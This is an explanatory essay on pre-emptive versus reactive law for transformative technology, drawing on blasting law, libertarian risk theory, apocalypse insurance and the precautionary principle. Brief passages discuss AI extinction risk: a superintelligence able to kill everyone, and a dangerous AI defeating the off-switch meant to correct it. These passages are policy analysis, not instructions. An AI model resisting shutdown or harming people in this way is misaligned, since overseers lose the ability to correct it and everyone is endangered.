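# Should Law Act Before or After Harm from Transformative Technology?

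## What it means for law to act before or after harm

Pre-emptive law restricts or conditions an activity before it has harmed anyone. Examples include licences, bans, safety standards and duties to test products. Reactive law applies once harm has occurred, as when a victim sues for damages or a prosecutor brings charges. Lawyers also call the two approaches "ex ante" (before the event) and "ex post" (after it). Pre-emptive law in this sense is unrelated to federal preemption, the American doctrine by which federal law displaces state law.

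The choice becomes contentious with a transformative technology, one that could change the whole economy or society and that spreads while people still understand its dangers poorly. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current example. Libertarians who favour a minimal state, which would only enforce contracts and protect people against force, theft and fraud, argue that the law should mostly wait and then make those who cause harm pay. Their opponents answer that some harms are too large or too final to deal with afterwards. Hardly anyone wants the law to act only before harm or only after it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American policymakers, expect that an effective regime will need both approaches. The disagreement is mostly about which should be the default and what justifies departing from it.

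### One hazard and the instruments for dealing with it

Explosives are an old technology with familiar dangers, so they show what the legal instruments do when the risk is known. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The owner of the garage and the owner of a car left there for repairs sued for the damage. The New York Court of Appeals decided their suit in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), which changed the state's law on blasting.

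A ban would have kept the dynamite away from the building. The US federal regulation *Areas where surface coal mining operations are prohibited or limited* forbids surface coal mining within 300 feet of an occupied dwelling, unless the owner consents in writing or an exception applies, such as one for existing rights. The Brooklyn garage was well within that distance, but this rule would not have applied, because it covers only coal mines and protects homes and public buildings but not garages.

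A licence allows only approved people to carry out an activity. The New Mexico Mining and Minerals Division's *Citizen's Guide to Coal Mine Blasting in New Mexico* (2017) describes two kinds of permission. The mine needs a permit, for which the operator must submit a blasting plan, and only a certified blaster may conduct the blasts. Certification requires at least a year of practical experience, an approved course and a test.

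A safety standard limits how the licensed blaster may work. The federal standard for surface coal mines, as FindLaw reproduces it, caps the speed at which the ground may shake at the nearest home: 1.25 inches per second up to 300 feet away, 1 inch per second up to 5,000 feet, and 0.75 beyond that. An operator who does not want to measure every blast with a seismograph can use a formula instead:

W = (D / Ds)²

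W is the maximum weight of explosive, in pounds, that the operator may detonate within any 8 milliseconds. D is the distance in feet to the nearest protected building, and Ds is a factor that rises from 50 for the closest buildings to 65 for the farthest. If the nearest house is 1,000 feet away, the factor is 55 and the operator may use about 331 pounds at a time. At 300 feet the limit is 36 pounds, and at the distance of the Brooklyn garage it would be 6.25 pounds.

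Disclosure duties require operators to tell neighbours about blasting but do not restrict the blasting itself. In New Mexico the operator must send a yearly blasting schedule to residences within half a mile of the site. Residents within half a mile of the permit area can also have the operator pay for a survey of their house before blasting, which records existing cracks. Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that there is money to compensate people for harm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and conditions for liability insurance* (1983), a mine operator must prove that it has insurance, or approved self-insurance, to get a permit. The policy must cover injury and property damage, including damage from explosives, for at least $300,000 per occurrence and $500,000 in total.

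The remaining instruments apply after the blast. In a negligence suit, the owner of a damaged building must prove that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. New York required that proof from 1893 on, unless the blast had thrown rock or other material onto the property. Neighbours found this hard to prove because the blaster controlled the site and the charges. In *Schlansky v. Augustus V. Riegel, Inc* (1961), a jury sided with the owners of houses 40 feet or more from the blasting, but the trial judge set the verdicts aside for lack of proof, and an intermediate court dismissed the complaints. The New York Court of Appeals then eased the rule slightly by allowing negligence to be inferred from extensive damage.

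Under strict liability, a blaster pays for the damage he causes however careful he was. The plaintiffs in *Spano* did not try to show carelessness, and Chief Judge Fuld held that they did not need to, because blasting carries a substantial risk whatever care the blaster takes, and the blaster should therefore be liable for the damage. They still had to show that the blast caused the damage. The contractors' expert attributed it to poor maintenance, and the court sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the evidence. Awards of about $4,400 for the garage and $329 for the car were still in doubt more than six years after the explosion.

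Ordinary damages of this kind compensate victims for their losses. Courts can add punitive damages beyond that amount to punish or deter. American courts generally reserve these for conduct worse than carelessness. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In Pennsylvania, for example, the statute *Causing or risking catastrophe* makes it a second-degree felony to cause a catastrophe recklessly.

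A government can use most of these instruments at once, often through separate institutions. New Mexico's mining regulators inspect each mine monthly and can fine an operator or, for extremely serious infractions, close all or part of the mine. If they find that a blast has damaged a house, they order the operator to keep it from happening again, but they cannot make the operator pay the homeowner. The homeowner has to settle with the company or go to court, where the survey from before the blasting becomes evidence.

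### Why the line is not sharp

Compulsory insurance does not fit neatly into a division between law that acts before harm and law that acts after it. The operator must buy it before the first blast, but its purpose is to ensure that a later damages award gets paid. Liability is also mixed. Curl and Rozenshtein class it as partly responsive, because it compensates victims, and partly preventive, because companies that expect to pay have a reason to avoid the harm. A New York contractor who read *Spano* in 1969 knew that he would have to pay for cracked walls from then on, and could use smaller charges or a different method of digging. How strongly he responded would depend on whether he expected the neighbours to sue and win, and on his finances, since a firm that is judgment-proof, or unable to pay what a court could award, has less to fear.

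Courts can also act before harm occurs. A neighbour who learns of the planned blast in time can ask for an injunction, an order that forbids the blast or sets conditions on it. Judges usually want to see that the harm is likely and that money would not make up for it, so they have to forecast much as a regulator does, though for one site and at one party's request. In the 1893 case that established the negligence rule, New York's judges confused charging for an activity's damage with stopping the activity. They refused compensation partly because, they said, it would keep a landowner from blasting and hold back the building of towns. Fuld pointed out in *Spano* that the plaintiff was asking who should bear the cost of the damage and had never asked for the blasting to stop.

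Some criminal offences fall between acting before harm and acting after it, because they punish dangerous conduct that injures no one. Under the New York Penal Law's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*, a person who recklessly creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else commits a misdemeanour. In Pennsylvania, recklessly risking a catastrophe with fire, explosives or other dangerous means is a third-degree felony. The state's courts applied that offence to men who had discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the prosecution needed to show only a risk of widespread injury or damage, even though government action had contained much of the pollution. Prosecutors can bring such a case after the dangerous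 act without waiting for a disaster, but an endangerment offence, unlike a licence, does not require anyone to get permission first.

### When a rule is written and when it is applied

Some of the confusion comes from conflating when officials write a rule with when they apply it. "Pre-emptive" and "reactive" describe when a rule is applied. The vibration limits for coal mines existed before today's blasts, and inspectors enforce them without waiting for a wall to crack. Strict liability for a blast in New York in 1975 also existed beforehand, but a court would apply it only after there was damage. The objection that liability "comes too late" is therefore correct about the payment, but people who blasted could know in advance that they would be liable for damage.

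In *Spano*, the court judged a 1962 blast in Brooklyn by a strict liability rule it announced in 1969, so the contractors could not have consulted the rule when they laid the charges. In *Carmel Associates, Inc. v. Turner*, another New York blasting case, the rule changed between the trial and the appeal. A contractor with an attentive lawyer might still have prepared for the change, because most American states had already adopted strict liability for blasting, and in *Schlansky*, the year before the Brooklyn blast, the Court of Appeals had remarked that a change would bring New York into line with them. People respond to the law they expect, and a published rule is the most reliable guide to that law but not the only one.

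If a legislature writes a licensing law in response to a disaster, the law is pre-emptive for future harm but comes too late to help the victims of that disaster. Anyone who claims that a government "acted in time" therefore needs to give the dates of both the rule and the harm it was meant to prevent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials who act before harm need a forecast. Regulators of blasting have one because the United States Bureau of Mines and the Office of Surface Mining studied how ground vibration affects buildings, and the regulators derived their limits from that research. A new technology may have no comparable research. Curl and Rozenshtein see prevention as more valuable where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy to help. They also warn that preventive rules risk being too broad, especially for a technology with as many uses as AI. Waiting lets lawmakers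 learn from what goes wrong, but the first victims must then seek compensation through procedures that may be slow, costly and uncertain.

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave this problem its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, attributes the later difficulty to people who have by then acquired an interest in the technology's continuing.

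Writers with opposite politics cite the same passage. The free-market writer Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), treats it as much the same thing as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Edge), presents it as a choice between regulating a technology while it is young and waiting at the risk of losing control. Genus and Stirling find it throughout the literature on "responsible innovation", whose authors want researchers and the public to examine a technology early. They complain, however, that these authors cite Collingridge more than they engage with him.

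In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, Gervais (2010) argues that regulators should hold back while a technology is unsettled, because early regulation is more likely to go wrong and cut off benefits that nobody foresaw. Yet when regulators do step in, he thinks the best framework is the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify restriction before it is scientifically established. Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, prefers remedies that come before the harm, arguing that decades of light internet regulation harmed privacy, equality and due process.

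Collingridge's dilemma cannot by itself settle whether law should act early or late, because it doesn't measure how bad an early mistake is compared with a late one. Collingridge mostly advised keeping mistakes correctable. He recommended that societies keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, and avoid depending on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. The same advice can apply to law, which also becomes entrenched. New York kept its negligence rule for blasting for 76 years before its highest court declared that the 1893 decision behind it was wrong. A legislature that fears both errors might write an early rule with an expiry date, or begin with a duty to report and leave a ban for later.

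### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Arguments from principle concern who may impose a risk on whom. New York's judges relied on one in an early canal case that Fuld quoted in *Spano*. They reasoned that the company had a right to dig and the neighbour had a right to an undamaged house, and that the company had to yield where the two rights conflicted. Seismograph readings can't be used to test that principle, and a regulator can't use it to work out how many pounds of explosive are safe at 300 feet.

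Economists model how much care blasters and neighbours would take under each legal rule, given assumptions about what they want, know and can afford. These models are good for exposing conditions that an argument leaves unstated, such as the blaster's ability to pay. Finding out whether real firms meet those conditions requires evidence about the firms.

Historical cases show the order of events, including when people first suspected a harm, who resisted control, and how much it cost to change course. This makes them a natural way to test the Collingridge dilemma. But they are a biased sample, because disasters that happened are much better documented than disasters that a rule prevented. Statistical studies can estimate the size of an effect. For example, a researcher could in principle compare damage from blasting in New York before 1969 with damage in states that already had strict liability.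 This method needs many similar accidents under different laws, so it cannot be used for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

Observing AI law provides the most direct evidence about AI, but so far this evidence is also the most limited. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number, and enacted almost 150. Researchers can already record how companies and courts respond to such laws, but finding out whether the laws reduce harm will take longer.

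## How libertarian theory treats the imposing of risk

Libertarians usually defend waiting by appeal to rights. They hold that people have rights over their bodies and property that no government granted, and that the law may use force only against those who violate them. Whether the law must therefore wait until someone gets hurt depends on whether exposing a person to danger already violates that person's rights. The owner of the Brooklyn garage plainly had a complaint once the 1962 blast had damaged it, but it is less clear whether he had one while the dynamite was still lying in the tunnel.

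### A dilemma about risk

If every risk to another person violated that person's rights, driving would require the consent of every pedestrian along the road, and lighting a fire would require the consent of everyone a spark might reach. Libertarians have traditionally held that people's ownership of their bodies protects them as strongly against a slight intrusion as against a grave one. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant that comes from cars, lawnmowers and the making of toasters, and whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. On the traditional view, people are protected against the itch as strongly as against the theft of a kidney, yet avoiding it would mean shutting down much of the world's economy.

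If instead only actual harm violates rights, a man may load one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, hold it to his neighbour's head and pull the trigger. Five times out of six the gun does not fire, and the man has not violated his neighbour's rights.

Permitting risks whose expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) falls below a threshold seems a natural compromise. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of the minimal state, considered such a threshold. According to Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Nozick thought libertarians could not use it because their tradition treats the theft of even a penny as a violation. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 has an expected harm of one penny, so someone who objects to the theft has no obvious ground for permitting the risk.

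Sobel also objects that a threshold would let a state hold a lottery that gave each citizen a tiny chance of losing his organs to patients who need them, without violating anyone's rights. Many people acting separately could each stay below the limit while together making someone's death very likely. He adds that a limit on the risk to each individual ignores how many individuals are at risk. It would treat the release of a chemical that kills one in a billion of those who inhale it the same way whether one person or a billion people inhaled it.

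### Nozick on crossing boundaries

In the fourth chapter of his book, Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary and asked whether the law may forbid every act that crosses it without consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his unexpected answer was no. Others may cross the boundary if they fully compensate the owner, which means leaving him no worse off than if nobody had crossed it. Lawyers call this protection a liability rule, whereas a property rule lets the owner refuse at any price. New York's treatment of blasting after *Spano* resembles a liability rule, since the contractor may go ahead but must pay for the damage. A neighbour who obtains an injunction has something closer to a property rule.

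Nozick saw several reasons why compensation after the fact may not be enough. Without them, his theory would have favoured reactive law, which lets people act first and pay later. One reason is that some injuries cannot be compensated. No sum restores a dead man to his former position, and Nozick's argument applies to maiming and lifelong enslavement too. A rule that allows such acts only if the victim is compensated forbids them in practice, because nobody can meet the condition.

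Even where compensation is possible, a person who crosses a boundary and pays only enough to leave the owner no worse off keeps the entire gain. Nozick thought a fair payment was the one the two would have agreed on. The best way to discover it is to make them negotiate beforehand, which means forbidding the act until the owner consents. Since negotiation is usually feasible, the owner of a right can usually refuse.

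Nozick's longest argument concerns fear. If a law let anyone break another person's arm for a fixed payment, the victims would receive the money, but many others would live in fear of an attack that never came and receive nothing. Making attackers pay for everyone's fear would not solve this neatly, because it is hard to say which attacker owes what to whom, and people who frighten others without breaking an arm might have to pay too. Forbidding the attacks would remove much of the fear. This is a reason for law to act before harm, but it has little force for the unrecognised dangers of a transformative technology, which frighten nobody until someone notices them.

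Nozick still allowed some dangerous activities. Sobel reports that Nozick proposed letting a polluting activity continue if those who benefit from it gain enough to compensate those who suffer from it, and actually pay them.

### What the law owes to the people it stops

Nozick also held that the law may forbid some acts that only risk harming others, but must then compensate people whom the ban disadvantages. He called this the principle of compensation. One objection is that either the law has a right to forbid the act and owes nothing, or it has no such right and should leave people alone. Nozick replied that the right to forbid an act can depend on paying compensation.

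Handfield explains in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that the compensation owed to someone who is stopped from doing something risky depends on what he was doing and why. Someone who threatens to play Russian roulette on a neighbour only to extract money for stopping receives nothing. If the activity is part of a trade that benefits both sides, as when a shop sells to a customer, anyone who interferes with it owes what bargaining would have produced. Most risky activities fit neither case, because the person has his own reasons for the activity but the people at risk would be better off if he were not there at all. He is compensated only for his "disadvantage", and Nozick admitted that he had no theory of what that meant.

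Handfield infers that losing an unimportant or socially undesirable activity is not a "disadvantage" in Nozick's sense. A man who enjoys playing Russian roulette on others is worse off when the law stops him, but he is not disadvantaged in this sense. This gives little guidance about a company that wants to sell a profitable but possibly dangerous product.

Nozick needed the principle of compensation to justify the state. He imagined a society without government in which people buy protection from private agencies and one agency becomes dominant. Some people who are not its clients still punish wrongdoers by their own methods, which might hurt the innocent. The dominant agency forbids them to use unreliable methods against its clients, and compensates the people this disadvantages with free or cheap protection. By doing so, it becomes a minimal state.

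Nozick's minimal state comes into existence by restricting conduct that might do harm but has not yet done any. A libertarian who accepts his argument therefore can't consistently say that the law must always wait for harm. He can still object that a particular licence or ban is unnecessary, or that the government has not compensated those who lose by it.

### Objections from outside and inside libertarianism

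Sobel credits Peter Railton's essay *Locke, Stock, and Peril* with opening this line of criticism. Railton doubted that morality could rest on boundaries like those between pieces of property, because people share an environment. He and Sobel both argue that Nozick's scheme gives too much power to anyone who refuses to be satisfied. Sobel's example is a man like Howard Hughes, who is very rich, terrified of contamination and uninterested in what industry produces. No payment will make him accept slightly dirtier air, so the polluters cannot compensate him and must stop.

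Measuring a person's loss by an objective standard of welfare would take away his veto. But officials would then decide what his health is worth to him, which is the kind of paternalism Nozick opposed. Some people also cannot be paid under any standard because they cannot be reached. Before modern transport, for example, a person who lit a fire could not have reached everyone whom the smoke slightly affected.

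When the risk is of death, it matters whether payment is for the risk or for the damage. Suppose that pollution gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. Each might accept a small sum for the risk. But if the polluter owes money only for actual damage, it must compensate the person who dies, and no sum can do that. Nozick suggested that people might sell to someone else, in advance, the right to collect compensation for their deaths. He also mentioned a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that everyone permit others to impose small risks in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Railton objected that this exchange would be unfair because people impose very unequal risks on one another.

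Sobel rejects the argument from fear as well. Libertarians hold that nobody has a duty to rescue a stranger who has fallen down a well. A person may rationally fear dying there, but libertarians don't conclude that passers-by owe him compensation for the fear. Sobel argues that if fear cannot create a duty in that case, it cannot turn an otherwise permissible act into a violation of rights. Railton seems more sympathetic to the argument from fear.

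Sobel's own remedy, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, is a sliding scale on which slighter violations need less justification. He suggests, as an illustration, that an act that harms someone must do at least twenty times as much good for others. If this rule is applied to expected harm, an act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10,000 loss would have to produce at least $200 of benefit. A flight does far more good than a game of Russian roulette, so the scale explains why an airline may fly over a house but a gunman may not play the game on its owner, even with so many chambers in the gun that the danger is the same.

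The test has serious drawbacks for libertarians. It could also justify a small tax on someone who would barely notice it, if the money did enough good. Courts and legislators would have to estimate harms and benefits before deciding what anyone was entitled to do, and libertarians turned to rights partly to avoid such estimates.

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, criticizes Nozick's argument from within libertarianism. He accepts that private agencies could form and that one could come to dominate without violating rights. He denies that it could then forbid outsiders' risky methods, because he finds Nozick's principles of risk and compensation "highly dubious". Nozick conceded that he had not worked out the exact principle. Warren adds that the agency needs the right to forbid methods merely because it does not know they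 are safe. The burden of proof then falls on the person who wants to act, much as it does under a licensing law. The anarchist Murray Rothbard had warned that once risk justifies force, there is almost no limit to what a government may forbid.

Warren thinks Nozick's failure gives people who believe in natural rights a reason to doubt that any state is justified. This makes Warren's criticism awkward for supporters of a minimal state, who might welcome an attack on pre-emptive law but would lose Nozick's defence of their own position. A theory that rejects Nozick's treatment of risk also needs another account of why the neighbour may object to having a revolver held to their head before it goes off.

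### Stopping an attack before it lands

Self-defence offers one account of when people may act against a risk before it causes harm. Libertarians generally accept that a person may use proportionate force against an attacker before the punch lands. Rothbard confined this to threats that are immediate and take the form of an overt act. The attacker clearly meets that test, but many dangerous people intend no harm. In an example from an online discussion of AI risk, a man stacks dynamite on his own land, beside his neighbour's house, and starts to set up a fuse because he thinks it looks impressive. It would be strange to tell the neighbour to wait for the explosion and then sue. The same reasoning might apply to a man who builds a nuclear reactor at home for research and trusts his own precautions more than his neighbours do. If the neighbours may stop him, it is because the danger is large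 and likely enough that a reasonable person would not tolerate it.

Sauer's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), published in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tried to specify how likely harm must be before the law may act. He rejected both banning all risk and waiting for harm to occur. He argued that even under strict liability, people endanger others through carelessness or misjudgement, that some of them cannot pay compensation, and that money is no remedy for many people who face death or serious injury.

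Some libertarians would allow intervention only against a "clear and present danger". Sauer thought they had not adequately explained or justified this test, and questioned whether it was too strict for modern technology. Suppose lorries keep delivering drums marked "toxic" to a farm above a region's drinking water, and the new owner politely refuses to explain. The drums may hold nothing toxic, so the test may not be met, but Sauer suggested that the neighbours should still be able to demand an answer.

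Sauer's standard uses the yearly chance that an activity will seriously injure or kill someone nearby. A court could stop an activity with a risk of about 1 in 100,000 or more, but would have no power over a risk of 1 in 10 million or less. At around 1 in a million, it would look for a compromise. Sauer started from lifetime risk, and considered 1 in 1,000 clearly too high, 1 in 10,000 debatable, and 1 in 100,000 trivial. A yearly risk of 1 in a million adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years, close to the debatable figure.

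Under this standard, a homeowner could block a tall building that had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of falling on his house in an earthquake, but he could not stop a neighbour's barbecue that had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of burning him. For a shed of explosives with a 1 in 1 million chance of a major explosion, Sauer suggested a concrete storage box costing a few hundred dollars, paid for in part by the worried neighbour.

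Under Sauer's proposal, complainants would first have to show a judge reasonable grounds for concern. The burden of proof would then shift to the defendant, who would have to satisfy a panel of experts and pay both sides' reasonable costs. A company with a hazardous new technology could ask for a ruling before it started, or try the technology on a small scale in a remote place. Sauer wanted these courts to replace regulatory agencies, but the courts' orders would still be pre-emptive law.

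Sauer's thresholds rest on his own sense of what risks people should tolerate, and they leave out the scale of the harm. James Johnston, an economist at Standard Oil of Indiana, criticized this omission in a published comment, arguing that the relevant quantity is probability multiplied by damage. The omission matters most for catastrophes. An activity with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of killing all eight billion people would cause 800 expected deaths a year, yet each person's risk would be too low for Sauer's courts to act.

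### Paying before the catastrophe

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares applies libertarian reasoning to the possibility that AI developers will cause everyone's death. He begins with insurance. If each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times his wealth, on average one of them will cause it, and the group can pay for it by pooling a tenth of each person's wealth. Someone who takes such a risk without the means to cover it keeps the profit if all goes well and leaves others with the loss if it doesn't. Soares regards this as a form of theft.

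Ordinary insurance does not work when the harm is extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so could sell cover very cheaply. Nozick's suggestion that people sell the right to compensation for their deaths fails too, since the buyers would also be dead. Soares concludes that a developer should be allowed to take the risk only if it first pays everyone whose life it endangers, an arrangement he calls "apocalypse insurance".

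He does not expect governments to adopt it. He would prefer a solution without coercion, but he advocates an international shutdown of AI development, enforced by states. His claim about libertarianism is only that someone who believes in property and free exchange can demand that developers either pay for the risk or stop, without making an exception to those beliefs.

A commenter on the proposal estimated what the payments might be. The commenter took a figure of 0.38 per cent for the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other assumptions were that the world is worth 20 years of its economic output and that developers would pay in 77 equal yearly instalments. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, the calculation runs:

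Value of the world: 20 × $100 trillion = $2,000 trillion

Expected loss: 0.0038 × $2,000 trillion = $7.6 trillion

Yearly payment: $7.6 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion

The commenter's figure of "about $100 billion" a year comes to roughly $12 for each of eight billion people. The commenter considered it a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. But under the same method, even someone whose conduct had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. Developers might also try to pay with promises, such as offering humanity a slightly larger share of whatever a future AI produces. Such an offer could look generous without reducing the danger.

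Soares's scheme also faces the Howard Hughes problem. Some people would accept a substantial risk of death for a million dollars, while someone who is already rich might refuse any amount. If everyone must agree, a single refusal would stop the developer.

Critics of the proposal also objected that there is no agreed probability from which to calculate the payment. Motor insurers can count past accidents, but no AI apocalypse has ever happened, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ widely. Raising the probability from 0.38 per cent to 10 per cent would raise the annual payment from $99 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Someone would have to choose the figure, and a high one could put a developer out of business without a ban. A critic sympathetic to libertarianism worried about giving lawmakers that much discretion, because they would be penalising people for harm that they had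 only predicted.

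## The case for the state acting first against catastrophe

Soares wants AI developers to pay before a catastrophe because nobody could collect from them afterwards. Many people who accept that premise draw the simpler conclusion that the state should restrict the dangerous activity. They object that reactive law relies on lawsuits, which need someone to sue, a defendant with money and a working court. The owner of the Brooklyn garage had all of these. At least one would be missing after an uncompensable harm, meaning a harm so large that no one could pay for it or so final that no one would be left to pay or be paid.

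The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Some technology could cause an uncompensable harm.
- The prospect of damages or prison restrains people only if they expect a court to be able to impose it, and only if they mind.
- After an uncompensable harm, courts could impose nothing, or a penalty far smaller than the harm.
- Nobody could reverse the harm, and lawmakers would have no second trial in which to apply what they had learned.
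- Restricting the activity beforehand would make the harm less likely, at an acceptable cost.
- The state should therefore restrict it beforehand.

This argument fits extinction better than an enormous disaster that humanity survives. If a virus escaped from a laboratory and killed fifty million people, courts and plaintiffs would remain, and lawmakers would have learned something. But the laboratory could not pay the damages, and the prospect of owing a thousand times its worth would deter its owners no more than the prospect of owing just enough to bankrupt it.

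Even when the risk is extinction, the law has options besides licences and bans. It can punish dangerous conduct even if it causes no harm, as Pennsylvania does with its offence of risking a catastrophe. But prosecutors would have to learn of the conduct in time and convince a jury that it was dangerous, which is difficult when experts disagree. Most critics of the argument accept that the dead cannot sue, but they doubt that restriction would work or think its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

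### Getting only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book with Soares on the danger of extinction from AI, develops the point about second trials most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He compares building an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, to launching a space probe. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further corrections.

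Collingridge advised societies to keep their mistakes correctable. The Viking engineers had done so, but their means of correction broke. A government that plans to switch off a dangerous AI system once it misbehaves is likewise relying on the switch to work.

Yudkowsky thinks that experience with weaker AI will help developers only in a limited way, because the first system able to kill everyone will differ from all those before it. One objection is that developers get many small tries, since they release one model after another and learn from faults in the weaker ones how to build the stronger ones. Yudkowsky answers with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 using what it had learned in the First World War. French commanders expected the forested Ardennes to delay a German army for at least three days, long enough to move troops there, but in 1940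 the Germans came through too quickly. France had only one try at the war as a whole, even though its soldiers had fought many battles.

His examples show that careful people can fail at something they get only one chance to do, but he picked them because they ended badly. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update, so a project with one launch isn't hopeless. AI belongs in this class only if developers will build a system that can and would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions.

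If Yudkowsky is right, regulators would also get only one try. An agency that licensed superintelligent systems would have no earlier disaster to calibrate its safety test against. This may be why he asks for a halt to development rather than licensing.

### Putting a price on extinction

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, tried to fit extinction into ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his cases was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, on Long Island. Physicists had considered whether its collisions might create "strangelets", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he meant as a low figure, and assumed a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million:

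Expected loss: 0.0000001 × $600 trillion = $60 million a year

On these assumptions, society should run the accelerator only if its yearly benefits exceed its running costs by more than $60 million. Posner did not want to leave that judgement to scientists whose careers depended on the machine, and he proposed that a board review hazardous research beforehand. He also suggested working backwards from a government's spending to the probability of disaster it implies. At his valuation of extinction, $6 million a year is the right amount to spend on removing a danger with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million.

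The probability is the weak point. If the chance of a strangelet disaster is 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss falls to $60,000 a year. Physicists have no past disasters to show which probability is right, so they must calculate it from theory, and their calculations may contain errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Even a small chance of such a mistake in the strangelet calculation may matter more than the tiny probability the calculation produced.

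A different problem arises when the loss has no upper limit. Suppose that counting all the future generations extinction would prevent multiplies Posner's $600 trillion by a million. A yearly probability of 1 in 10 trillion would then produce the same expected loss of $60 million. Anyone could demand a ban on almost anything by describing a terrible outcome that nobody can completely rule out. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Supporters of the accelerator could make the same kind of argument, since its discoveries might one day save humanity from something else, and nobody has grounds for saying which remote possibility is more likely.

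This is a good reason to distrust a ban that rests only on a tiny probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to restricting AI, because most people who favour restrictions put the probability at several per cent or far higher, though they have difficulty defending those estimates.

### Precaution and the risks it creates

The precautionary principle is designed for decisions in which the probabilities are missing or in dispute, but its versions vary widely. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992 as one of the milder versions. The declaration holds that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is more demanding. It puts more emphasis on taking measures and places the burden of proof on whoever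 proposes the activity (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*).

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, finds mild versions of the precautionary principle sensible but objects that strong versions give no guidance, because restrictions also create risks. If a new medicine is kept off the market until its maker proves it safe, the regulator protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. A rule against every unproven risk would forbid both running the stations and closing them. Sunstein thinks such a rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

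Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, nevertheless argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst outcome when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss is worth avoiding, even at a low probability. Politicians are also tempted to delay when precautions would burden voters now and benefit them only in the distant future. Both arguments aim to correct predictable mistakes, so someone who simply multiplies probabilities by losses could accept them.

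Sunstein's remaining argument relies on a distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists often call this kind of uncertainty "Knightian", after Frank Knight. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate an expected loss. One alternative is to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

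Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an engineered microbe that might cure a common disease or might start a pandemic that kills a billion people. If it bans the microbe, the worst outcome is that the disease keeps killing 100,000 people a year, or ten million over a century. Maximin therefore favours the ban, however promising the cure looks.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a later article that mentions AI as a possible application, describes the limits of this reasoning. Eliminating the worst case may impose high risks and costs, give up large benefits, including possible "miracles", or create new dangers whose probability is equally unknown. If the banned microbe were the only defence against a natural pandemic that could also kill a billion people, banning and permitting it would have the same worst case, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either.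 Anyone using the catastrophic version of the principle must therefore first show that the catastrophic danger comes mainly from permitting the technology.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

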